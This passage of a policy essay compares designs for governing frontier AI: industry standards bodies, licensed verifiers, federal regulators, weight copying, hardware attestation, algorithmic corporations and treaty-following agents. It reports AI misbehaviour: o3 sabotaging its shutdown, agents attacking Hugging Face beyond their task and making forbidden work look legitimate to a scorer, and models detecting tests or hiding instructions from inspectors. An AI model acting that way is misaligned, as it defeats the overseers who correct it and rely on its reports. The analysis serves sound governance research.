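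The law may also require supervision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC could review the expulsion. The judges thought a private body probably cannot exercise such power without government review. A private AI authority trying to force a company out of the market would face the same objection.

The brokers' system took decades to reach this form. By law, FINRA's predecessor was under SEC oversight from its start in 1939, but Congress did not make membership compulsory until 1983.

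### The planned Standards Authority

Demis Hassabis proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026, when he was running Google's AI work. He gave up that role in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind (The National, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026). Under his proposal, the United States would lead the body, which would test frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). He expected industry to provide most of the funding because the body would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power.

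Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took up the idea. Their talks began before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, and OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. The companies first wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected, according to 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards before the government got further involved.

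The plan has FINRA's name attached to it but lacks the two features that matter most.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Undecided |
| Government supervision | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out |
| Main tasks | Writing rules, inspecting firms, punishing breaches | Standards for testing and incident reports, certifying auditors |

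李 reports that the Authority would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. This comes close to a power to interpret the rules, and it is arguably the most useful part of the plan. If the Authority had existed in 2025, it might have ruled on whether Google's making Gemini 2.5 Pro available as "experimental" counted as a release.

The body had no confirmed launch by early December 2026. One news aggregator has described it as already launched, but that claim remains unconfirmed.

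Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. His company competes with all three founders, so he has a motive for the accusation, though that doesn't make it false. If the Authority required a $10 million test, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the test, while one with $50 million would spend 20%. The plan reportedly leaves Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, which reduces this burden but also means the rules will miss some capable models at first.

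Capture is a risk even without bad intentions. FINRA has 3,000 members, so it can offend any one of them without endangering its budget. If three companies each paid a third of the Authority's budget and one left, the Authority would lose a third of its staff or computing power. The working group has considered prominent outsiders as leaders, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who advised President Biden on science. Its list of possible scientific advisers includes Beth Barnes, who founded METR. Some people on the list had not been approached. Choosing Barnes would also create a conflict of interest, since the Authority would certify auditors and METR does similar work.

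An industry body could start without waiting for Congress, and the companies that founded it would know their systems better than any regulator. It could become a respectable interpreter of the rules if it published reasoned rulings, heard complaints from customers and smaller companies, and collected several years' funding in advance. It would still have no way to keep a company that wanted to leave.

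### Licensed verifiers that compete

Gillian Hadfield, one of the two economists who developed the single-interpreter model, has also proposed a different design with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In what they call regulatory markets, the government decides which outcomes companies must achieve and licenses private regulators to work out how. Each company must hire one of these regulators. The regulators compete to find cheaper or better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients fall short of the required outcomes.

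Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has proposed a voluntary version in which private bodies would operate under government supervision and developers that joined one would gain protection from some lawsuits. An early version of California's SB 813 offered a similar incentive. It would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and a certified developer sued for injury or damage could have cited its certificate in its defence. Under such schemes, a lenient decision by the private body can leave third parties exposed to the risk and also weaken their claim for compensation.

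The FRONTIER Act would make part of this design compulsory. The bill's duties rise with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* (2026), a newsletter article critical of the bill, describes the version introduced in July. Large developers would have to publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license these organisations.

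The verifier would judge whether the plan itself is good enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, including when the company uses a model internally. This would close the main loophole in the Illinois law, which lets a developer pass by carefully following a weak plan. It would also make the verifier an interpreter of the rules, because the verifier would have to decide what "adequate" means. Fathom (2026), which campaigns for such laws, praised the bill for setting one public standard while letting verifiers improve their methods, but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits.

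Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, so verifiers would face the same incentive problems as ordinary auditors. Europe has long used a similar system for medical devices. Governments license private companies called notified bodies, and a manufacturer picks one to certify its product. In 2012 British journalists posed as the makers of a fictitious hip implant with a dangerous design and found at least one notified body prepared to approve it. The EU tightened its licensing rules in 2017. Too few notified bodies then qualified in time, queues grew, and in 2023 the EU had to give manufacturers several more years to obtain new certificates.

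That market was first too lenient and then too small. Frontier AI could have both problems at once, since only a few organisations can evaluate the strongest models. Amuse on X worries most about the shortage, which could keep a new company waiting until its money runs out, but acknowledges that the bill tries to address this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the verifiers' capacity and independence and on barriers to new verifiers. The high thresholds also protect small developers until they grow.

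### A federal body

The US government already has a centre that tests AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its assessments. Two former government officials told the news agency that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to the White House.

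An interpreter cannot coordinate anyone unless it publishes its work, however good that work is. Some people welcome the centre's closer link to the White House because it could bring more money and attention, but the link also makes the centre's judgments depend more on one administration. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reported that the bill would authorise the centre to develop guidance and benchmarks. But the resulting standards would be voluntary.

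OpenAI also wants a stronger centre. In June 2026 it proposed that Congress turn the main state laws into a federal law, override the states, and make the centre the government's leading institution for the subject, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, would go further and have a government agency itself review the most advanced models.

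Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) sets out the fullest plan for a federal regulator. The regulator would set binding standards, drawing on industry practice, the government's own analysis and independent research. It could also intervene in an emergency that the standards did not foresee, subject to prompt court review. Standards could never fall below a level already set, which would give enforcers the stability they need but make it hard to correct a standard that turned out to be strict and useless. The plan would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it, according to the same group's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, so enforcers would have less reason to rely on it towards the end.

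A federal regulator would have broader coverage than an industry body, bind developers more firmly, and not depend on them for funding. Its independence from the president is less certain. Congress can pass a law protecting regulators from dismissal, but in March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, even though a 1914 law allowed this only for specific failings such as neglect of duty. A president could dismiss an AI regulator's leaders in the same way after an unwelcome ruling.

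### One interpreter or several

None of the candidates is safe to rely on alone. A single body can miss a danger, come under the industry's influence, or fall silent, as CAISSI did. A body able to slow down the whole industry, as Hassabis proposed, would also hold enormous power over companies and the governments that depend on their products. Critics of central control therefore favour several partly independent authorities that adjust to each other, an arrangement political scientists call polycentric governance.

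Research on American policing by Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues suggests that the right number of bodies depends on the task. In the cities they studied, large central police departments did not patrol better than small local ones, but forensic laboratories and training worked well when a few larger organisations provided them for many departments. Policing is, however, a distant comparison for frontier AI.

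Testing benefits from having several bodies do it. Suppose each of two evaluators has a 20% chance of missing a serious danger. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it only 4% of the time. But evaluators that use the same methods will often make the same mistakes. If a shared blind spot hides the danger from both 10% of the time, and each still misses it 20% of the time overall, both miss it about 11% of the time. To get the full benefit, the evaluators need independent methods and sources of information.

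Interpretation is different because competing interpreters can bring back the problem that a single interpreter solves. Take the developer that would save $55 million by cutting its tests short but lose $81 million if both its cloud provider and the hospitals suspended it. Neither partner wants to act alone. If one interpreter serves both partners and is 80% likely to call the shortened test a breach, the developer's expected loss is $64.8 million, which is more than it would save, so it runs the full test.

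Now suppose the cloud provider follows one interpreter and the hospitals follow another. Each interpreter is 80% likely to find a breach, and their rulings are independent. Both partners act only when both interpreters find a breach, which happens 64% of the time. The expected loss falls to $51.8 million, so the developer cuts the test, even though neither interpreter has become more lenient. The developer benefits from their disagreements and would benefit more if it could choose one of the interpreters.

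The partners could agree in advance to suspend a developer if either interpreter rules against it. This would raise the chance of a joint suspension to 96%, but it would also make wrongful suspensions more common. If each interpreter wrongly condemned acceptable conduct 5% of the time, a developer that had done nothing wrong would be suspended almost 10% of the time.

A common appeal body is usually a better solution. In this example, the two interpreters disagree in 32% of cases. If an appeal body settled those cases and found a breach in 80% of them, the chance of a joint suspension would be about 90% and the developer's expected loss would be $72.6 million, enough to deter it. Competing verifiers would then resemble lower courts, which can disagree for a while without permanently dividing the law. The power to revoke a verifier's licence under the FRONTIER Act doesn't settle these disagreements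 by itself, because revocation is a later penalty for a bad verifier and doesn't establish what the standard required in the disputed case.

No body above countries could interpret the rules for frontier AI. The Paris call for AI safety and security, which Canada, five other countries and ten AI companies have signed, includes a commitment to common technical standards. Its signatories wrote that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the pledge. According to The National, the principles that King Charles presented in London in December 2026 call for developers and the companies that use their models to accept "proportionate responsibility"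 for foreseeable harm. The principles are not meant to shape a regulatory system, so no regulator will decide what is proportionate.

If the Court of Justice and an American regulator read the same words differently, no higher court could settle the matter. A cloud provider that serves both markets could follow the stricter ruling everywhere. But unless its competitors did the same, a developer could move its business to one that followed the more lenient ruling.

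## How does copying AI systems make rules harder to enforce?

A developer needs months to move its business to a more lenient country, but a trained AI model can be copied there in an afternoon. A model's weights are stored as a file. For a model with a trillion one-byte weights, that file is one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Anyone who has the file can run a copy of the system.

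Running a copy costs more than storing one. A model of that size needs about eight of the largest AI chips, and a server with that many costs several hundred thousand dollars. That is still far less than training, which can cost a frontier developer hundreds of millions. The number of people who could break a rule can therefore grow very quickly, although every running copy needs chips and electricity. Ball (2025) overstates the point in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* by calling AI systems "infinitely scalable and replicable" because they are software.

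Developers of open-weight models publish the file containing the model's weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Developers of closed-weight models keep that file private and let customers use the model through a website or another interface, but the model can still spread if somebody steals the file.

### A release cannot be recalled

A government can still restrict a closed model after its release. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department only had to instruct one company because Anthropic controlled access to the models.

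A similar order would have much less effect on an open-weight model. The European Commission could stop a company from offering the model in the EU, but copies that people had already downloaded would keep working. Ball points out that people who hold the weights can remove the model's safeguards, often with very little computing power, and that the developer often cannot monitor what they do with the model.

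A heavy fine for a careless release, or for security so poor that someone stole the weights, may still make the next developer more careful. But it does not remove the capability from the people who now have it. A ban on a stolen model could hurt only its lawful users, since the thieves would ignore it. Because penalties can't undo a theft, it is more worrying that most signatories of the 2023 White House commitments published no evidence of how they protected their weights.

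A government can do little after an open model is released, so the tests before release matter more. Suppose there is a 5% chance that testers missed a dangerous ability that would cause $100 million of harm a month. If the model is closed and its developer disables the ability after three months, the expected harm is $15 million. If the model is open and criminals use it for three years, the expected harm is $180 million. Testers would have to cut the chance of missing such an ability from 5% to about 0.4% to make the open release as safe as the closed one. This comparison somewhat overstates the harm from open models, because potential victims would improve their defences during those three years.

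### Holders that can ignore a boycott

In the example of the cloud provider and the hospitals, the threat of a joint boycott deterred the developer from cutting the tests short because a boycott would cost it $81 million, while shorter tests would save only $55 million. Suppose a company in another country runs a copy of the same model and could also save $55 million by skipping the tests. If it does only a tenth as much business with those partners, a boycott would cost it $8.1 million, so it would skip the tests. It might also win customers from the developer that followed the rules.

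Governments can enforce rules against some of these companies from a distance. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, suggest imposing requirements at chokepoints such as access to the American market and to computing power. This should work against a company that wants American customers, but much less well against a criminal group with its own chips or a foreign government that wants the model for itself.

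Copies can also make a boycott easier. A hospital that can run an open-weight model on its own computers loses less when it stops buying from a developer, so it has less reason to tolerate a breach.

### When one breach is enough

Suppose 100 independent organisations hold a dangerous model, and each has a 1% chance of breaking a safety rule in a given year. The chance that all of them comply that year is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In general, if each of n organisations breaks the rule with probability p, all of them comply with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

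| Number of holders | Chance that all comply if each has a 1% chance of a breach | Highest chance of a breach per holder for 95% full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 5% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.005% |

How much a single violation matters depends on the rule. An overseer can tolerate one holder in 100 sending spam, since that does about a hundredth of the possible damage, but one holder helping someone build a biological weapon may be a disaster. A rule that holders must keep the weights secret is especially fragile, because a single leak gives the weights to people who never agreed to the rule.

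The calculation assumes that the holders' breaches are unrelated. At the other extreme, a shared mistake might cause all 100 to break the rule together in 1% of years. All of them would then comply in 99% of years, but any breach would involve every holder. Identical copies make breaches more likely to coincide because they share the same flaws, at least until their owners modify them.

Enforcement also gets more expensive as more parties hold copies of the system. If each audit cost $1 million, auditing 100 holders annually would cost $100 million a year. If a developer has published the weights, there is no list of holders to audit.

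### Was this the version that was tested?

An auditor's report may describe a model that nobody uses any more. According to Ball, developers were already updating their models' weights almost weekly in early 2025. If each update had a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance that a year of weekly updates would introduce none would be about 35% (0.98⁵²).

Sometimes the tested version differs from the public one on purpose. When Anthropic's models compromised real systems during evaluations, the company was testing them without the extra safeguards on its public models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Testing this way is a sensible way to measure what the underlying model can do, but the results provide little evidence of how well the public product's safeguards work.

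An auditor can easily solve part of the problem by computing a hash of the weights file, which is a short code that changes if even one weight changes. If the file in use later gives the same hash, it contains the weights that the auditor tested. The company still has to show that its servers run that file. The auditor also has to record the model's instructions, tools and filters, because the same weights can behave very differently when these change. Since a trivial change and a dangerous one both change the hash, somebody must decide which changes require a new test.

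The origin of a model's weights is hard to check because they depend on the training code and data, the software, the chips and the random numbers drawn during training. Hatta (2026) explains in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that publishing the weights alone does not let outsiders confirm that a model came from the training its developer describes, so users cannot rule out that somebody planted harmful material in the training data. Hatta recommends "reproducible builds", in which anyone who starts from the declared ingredients gets exactly the same file. Researchers have reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly, but retraining a large language model costs far too much for most outsiders. An exact match would also show only how a model was made, and an honestly described model can still be dangerous.

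Ball would avoid some of these difficulties by regulating the company instead of individual models. The rules would cover the company's safety and security practices and all of its models, including those it uses only internally, so a model would still be covered after an update. This approach suits a handful of frontier developers but does not help with outsiders who have downloaded a copy of a model.

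### Responsibility for many instances

When one system runs as many instances, the simplest approach is to hold the person or company that deployed it responsible for all of them. A Canadian tribunal did something similar for a single system in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case in support of its proposed registry, which would tie every AI agent to an identified person or company. The paper leaves open whether someone who deploys a swarm of agents should be liable for its actions even if they were not careless.

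This approach suits the breach of Hugging Face because all of the roughly 700 attacking agents belonged to OpenAI. It is harder to apply when the agents belong to several companies. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who asks an AI agent to speed up a home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself and brings in models from other companies, and together they use a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some agents no longer exist and nobody can establish who approved the connection.

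The article distinguishes two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects an AI's action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identification sorts instances into groups that pursue the same goals, so that the law can penalise the AI system itself. The case for thick identification is that people who use an agent to save themselves work cannot supervise its every decision. By analogy, if a shop worker kills someone, punishing only the shop would do little to deter future killings.

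A penalty deters an AI system only if it interferes with the system's goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, nothing deters Betty. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty did. Copies of an AI system could be in either position, so deleting the guilty copy might not deter any of them.

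An experiment by Palisade Research offers a little evidence on how models treat their copies. In its first version, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Models that had already resisted shutdown resisted more often when told that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend their self-interest to their copies. But the models may simply have responded to a prompt that made shutdown sound more serious.

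### A company run by AI systems

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", to avoid the need to work out each copy's goals. Identified people would own the A-corp and AI systems would run it. It could own money and computing power, make contracts, sue and be sued.

The owner would give one AI manager a secret digital key. The manager could then issue narrower permissions to other instances, such as a right to spend up to $100, and anyone dealing with them could check these permissions against a public registry. Whatever an instance did with the A-corp's credentials would legally be the A-corp's act. A victim would not have to find out which of 17 copies was at fault, because a court could take the A-corp's assets.

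The registered owner provides thin identification. Thick identification is supposed to follow from self-interest. Every AI system needs computing power to pursue its goals, so the manager has a reason to share control only with instances whose goals match its own. A-corps whose managers choose the wrong instances will waste their assets and disappear.

The proposal is ingenious, and its great advantage is that a court never has to decide what counts as "the same" AI. It works best for business dealings, where both sides want to know who the other is. It helps less against an intruder, which has no reason to show its credentials. Arbel and colleagues recognise that accidents and deception are a problem for a voluntary scheme, so they want the law to require registration and to make businesses check it. Unregistered agents would then struggle to buy computing power. But the agents that attacked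 Hugging Face were already running on computers OpenAI had provided. Blycha and colleagues also warn that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

Another weakness is limited liability, which the proposal would keep by default. Suppose an owner puts $1 million into an A-corp that has a 5% chance of causing $100 million in damage. A $100,000 precaution would reduce that chance to 1%. It would save society $4 million on average but the owner only $40,000, so the owner would not pay for it unless they had at least $2.5 million at stake. The law would therefore need to require enough capital or insurance. According to the article, courts can already hold owners personally liable when a company has too little capital. The article also leaves open the option of removing the limit altogether.

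Market competition may also favour A-corps that break the law. Suppose the assets of law-abiding A-corps grow by 10% a year and those of law-breakers by 15%, but courts seize everything owned by 2% of the law-breakers each year. The law-breakers' total assets still grow by almost 13% a year. Courts would have to catch more than 4.3% of them each year for the law-abiding group to grow faster. Competition might well produce A-corps with coherent goals, but they will obey the law only if somebody detects enough breaches.

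How strongly AI systems would respond to legal penalties is also uncertain. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour when the legal incentives change, but this is weaker evidence of how AI systems would respond to a lawsuit that might come years later. An AI system might also obey the law only until it had enough assets to defy it. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can seize property they can see, and that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping a rogue one. The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mostly for crime.

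The registry and the digital permissions would make harm easier to trace even if AI systems did not respond to penalties. Most importantly for frontier developers, an A-corp would not shield a company from liability for negligently creating a harmful system. Without that exception, a developer could put its riskiest agents into a thinly funded A-corp and avoid liability for the damage they caused.

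### How long a rule for a few developers lasts

A rule that binds only a few closed developers can keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation until an open-weight model catches up. On 16 October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as high on cyber capabilities as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a lag of four to seven months that July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

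| What the tests measured | Published | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber capability (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Visual and spatial reasoning (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber capability (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The tests differ, so the table doesn't show that the lag is growing. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two. It also notes that some testers use outside hosting companies that may run open models badly, which would make the lag look longer than it is.

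The average lag can be misleading on the hardest tasks. British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on exercises based on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser. It did much worse than the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, but its safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping with attacks.

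Even a lag of six or seven months can be valuable. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model, which could find more than 10,000 software vulnerabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A lag of that length would have given defenders until about October or November to repair the weaknesses before an open model could find them too. In June, Andrew Strait, an official at AISI, warned that open models could soon match Mythos's cyber capabilities, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

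A month of compulsory testing uses up about a sixth of a six-month lead. In September, Amodei discussed a much longer slowdown of one or two years. If the closed developers stopped improving their models for that long and the open ones kept their pace, the open ones would catch up within about seven months, and the rest of the slowdown would hold back only the companies that had agreed to it. But open developers might slow down too if they rely on distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of closed ones. The lag measured during a race is therefore not a reliable guide to what would happen in a slowdown.

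### What open weights make possible

Restricting open weights would also have drawbacks. Users can adapt an open model to their own needs and collaborate on it more easily, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. Ball writes that open models also support competition and scientific research, and in April 2025 he thought their benefits probably outweighed the extra risks even at the frontier. He also wrote that this could change with later models, and models' cyber capabilities have grown a great deal since then.

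The greatest benefit of open models for oversight is that anyone can examine them without the developer's permission. METR and Apollo Research have to negotiate what they may see and publish about a closed model. A researcher who has downloaded the weights can publish a harsh report without losing access, and other researchers can repeat the tests on the same file. A hospital can also keep using the version an auditor tested, because no company can change it remotely. An order like the one to Anthropic in June would not have switched off a copy on the hospital's own computers.

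Outside scrutiny of open models is limited because few researchers can afford to run the largest ones. When an outsider finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model, the developer can fix it for every user. Finding such a flaw in an open model warns defenders but may also help attackers, and the developer cannot fix the copies already in circulation. A developer can get some of the benefit of outside scrutiny without publishing a model by giving copies to selected inspectors, but this would not help a small company that wants to adapt the model or a researcher the developer would never select.

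## Can copied AI systems help parties keep agreements?

An inspector with a copy of an AI system can test it in thousands of invented situations before anyone relies on it, which is impossible with a minister or a chief executive. Four proposals use copies in this or a similar way to make promises more reliable. Some of the technology exists, but no publicly known agreement between frontier developers or governments depends on it yet.

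| Proposal | What people have tried | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Give the other party a copy of the system to inspect | Checking which software a remote computer runs | Predicting from a copy whether a developer will keep a promise |
| Build agents that refuse to break an agreement | Training models on written principles and having them argue legal cases | Agents that reliably obey a treaty against their owner's wishes |
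| Let all parties use the same AI interpreter | Testing how models read legal texts | Parties accepting a model's ruling as final |
| Use many copies of an AI system as auditors | Analysing the records of the Hugging Face attack | Relying on the results without close human checks |

### Inspecting a copy

In the one-off release game, both developers broke their promise to wait and got 2 each instead of 3. They can do better if each lets an AI agent decide when to release its new model and shows the other developer the agent's program before they play. Suppose both submit the same program, which waits if the other program is identical to it and otherwise releases early. Both agents then wait, and each developer gets 3. If one developer submits a different program, its rival's agent releases early, so that developer gets at most 2.

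Keeping the promise is now an equilibrium, even without repeated rounds, fines or an outside judge. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä discusses it as one way AI systems might make binding promises, but doubts that it suits systems like today's. The argument assumes that each side can read the other's program, and large AI models are opaque. Leskelä points out that researchers still mostly don't understand the nervous system of a worm with only 302 neurons.

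Parties can check that two files are identical without understanding how the system works, but this helps only if they run the same system. Otherwise an inspector has to predict a copy's behaviour from tests, but tests can miss rare failures, and the model may detect that it is being tested. Leskelä adds that a system could secretly change something in its surroundings before the inspection. For example, it might leave instructions on another server for a program that nobody inspects.

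### Is the copy the system in use?

A developer could give the inspector a well-behaved model and run a different one. Comparing hashes, the fingerprints of the two files, would expose the switch only if the inspector knew which file the developer's server was using. Hardware attestation addresses this gap by making the server's own processor report what it has loaded:

1. The inspector computes the hash of the copy it examined.
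2. When the developer's server starts, its processor records hashes of the software it loads. That software then records the hash of the model weights.
3. The inspector sends the server a new random number. The processor signs this number and the hashes with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
4. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the hashes. The random number shows that the developer has not replayed an old answer.

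Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell processors that support attestation, mainly so that customers can trust a rented computer with their data. A valid attestation shows that one machine had loaded the expected software and weights at about the time of the check. The hashes also have to cover the model's instructions and tools. Even then, attestation cannot show that the system is safe, or that the developer's managers will do what the system decides.

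Checking one machine does not reveal what other machines are running. Suppose a developer lists 1,000 servers and runs a forbidden model on ten of them. An inspector who checks 50 at random has a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and would have to check about 260 for a 95% chance. If the developer leaves the ten off the list, checking the listed servers will never reveal them. The inspector would then need another way to account for the developer's chips, such as sales records or electricity use.

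The signatures are also less secure when the suspected cheat owns the machine. In October 2025 security researchers showed that they could extract attestation keys from an up-to-date Intel system by attaching equipment costing less than $1,000 to the server's memory. Anyone with such a key can sign false reports, so inspectors would also want seals or cameras on the machines.

About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were instances of an internal OpenAI research model, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could only read what the agents had done and could not test the model in other situations. An agreement could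 require developers to keep a sealed copy for such inquiries, on premises where the weights are unlikely to leak.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that would obey their government unless an instruction would breach a named treaty. The aim is to remove the later choice that causes time inconsistency. A government that has promised not to attack another country's power grid may want to attack it in a crisis, but its agents would refuse the order. The other country might also need to send fewer inspectors, whose visits can expose military secrets.

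Before accepting a task or taking a step, the agent would look for ways the plan might breach the treaty, find the relevant provisions and consider their plausible meanings. If the text was unclear, it could consult other international law or the rulings of a body attached to the treaty. It would then estimate the chance that the plan was a breach and refuse if this exceeded an "acceptable legal risk", which the treaty could define. That limit would have to be low, because if agents took 1,000 decisions that each had a 4% chance of being a breach, they would commit about 40 breaches.

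The agent is therefore the first interpreter of the treaty. By default it would apply the rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which gives words their ordinary meaning in light of context and the treaty's purpose. The states could instead write special rules and set up their own arbitral body. An agent's reading would guide its own conduct but would not bind anyone else. Final authority would preferably stay with independent human experts, so the proposal still needs a recognised interpreter, though perhaps one with fewer cases to decide.

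A loyal agent that is good at legal argument might look for loopholes. Treaties bind states, so it could reason that they do not bind software, just as private companies have no direct duties under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* offers several answers:

- States can name the covered agents in the treaty, by model family or by registered instance.
- They can agree that an agent's conduct counts as the conduct of the state that deployed it. The article argues that existing law on state responsibility already allows this reading, without making the agent a legal person.
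- Because AI agents can read very long documents, drafters can test the text for likely exploits and write in a response to each one.

Naming the agents in the treaty deals fairly well with the argument that it doesn't apply to them. The treaty has to name agents in every government department, or a state could give the forbidden task to one that isn't named. Lengthening the text works less well, because drafters cannot foresee everything and each new clause may conflict with another.

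Agents may also understand a rule and still break it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had clear instructions to use only one particular weakness in each target, and METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. They put enormous effort into making forbidden solutions look legitimate because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had no such check. Agents with similar training might learn to produce a convincing legal argument instead of keeping to the treaty.

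Reading their arguments may not expose the problem. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked AI models to identify rules of customary international law, which arises from what states do and accept as binding. The models described the correct method and gave plausible answers, but further questioning revealed that they had searched the general literature instead, including unsuitable sources such as reports by nonprofits.

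Models can write good legal prose. Researchers anonymously submitted AI-written arguments to the 2025 Jessup competition, a leading student contest in international law. Judges gave the arguments average to superior scores but found their substantive analysis deficient. *Treaty-Following AI* describes current agents as too unreliable for direct use. States could later test agents until both sides accept their readings of a treaty, whether or not the agents reason like lawyers. The states would still need attestation or a similar method to show that they had deployed the agents they tested.

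The proposal concerns states, but frontier developers could build a common code of conduct into their agents in much the same way. A treaty could also oblige governments to pass laws requiring this.

### One interpreter in many copies

Two governments' agents might read the same treaty differently. To prevent this, the parties could all run copies of one AI interpreter and accept its rulings. A developer could ask in advance whether three weeks of testing are adequate, and its cloud provider and customers could put the same question to their own copies. The answers would be quick, cheap and available to everyone, which is much of what enforcers need from an interpreter. If the copies always agreed, they would also prevent the split rulings that weaken a joint suspension when a developer's partners follow separate interpreters.

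The parties could also seal a copy of an AI system when they sign, record its hash and consult it if they later disagree about what they meant. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could let an institution preserve a detailed account of its goals, and keep pursuing them, for millions of years. A treaty's reference copy would need to last only a few years, but it would still lack information about technology developed after the signing. The parties could describe that technology to it, but they might disagree about the description.

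Copies make rulings more consistent, not more accurate. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which happens with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, or 89.6%.

Three identical copies make the same mistakes, so their majority is right only 80% of the time. Models from different developers may fall between identical copies and fully independent judges. In the third column below, the judges share one answer in half of the cases and decide independently in the other half.

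| Number of judges | Unrelated mistakes | Shared answer in half of the cases | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.8% | 80% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.0% | 80% |

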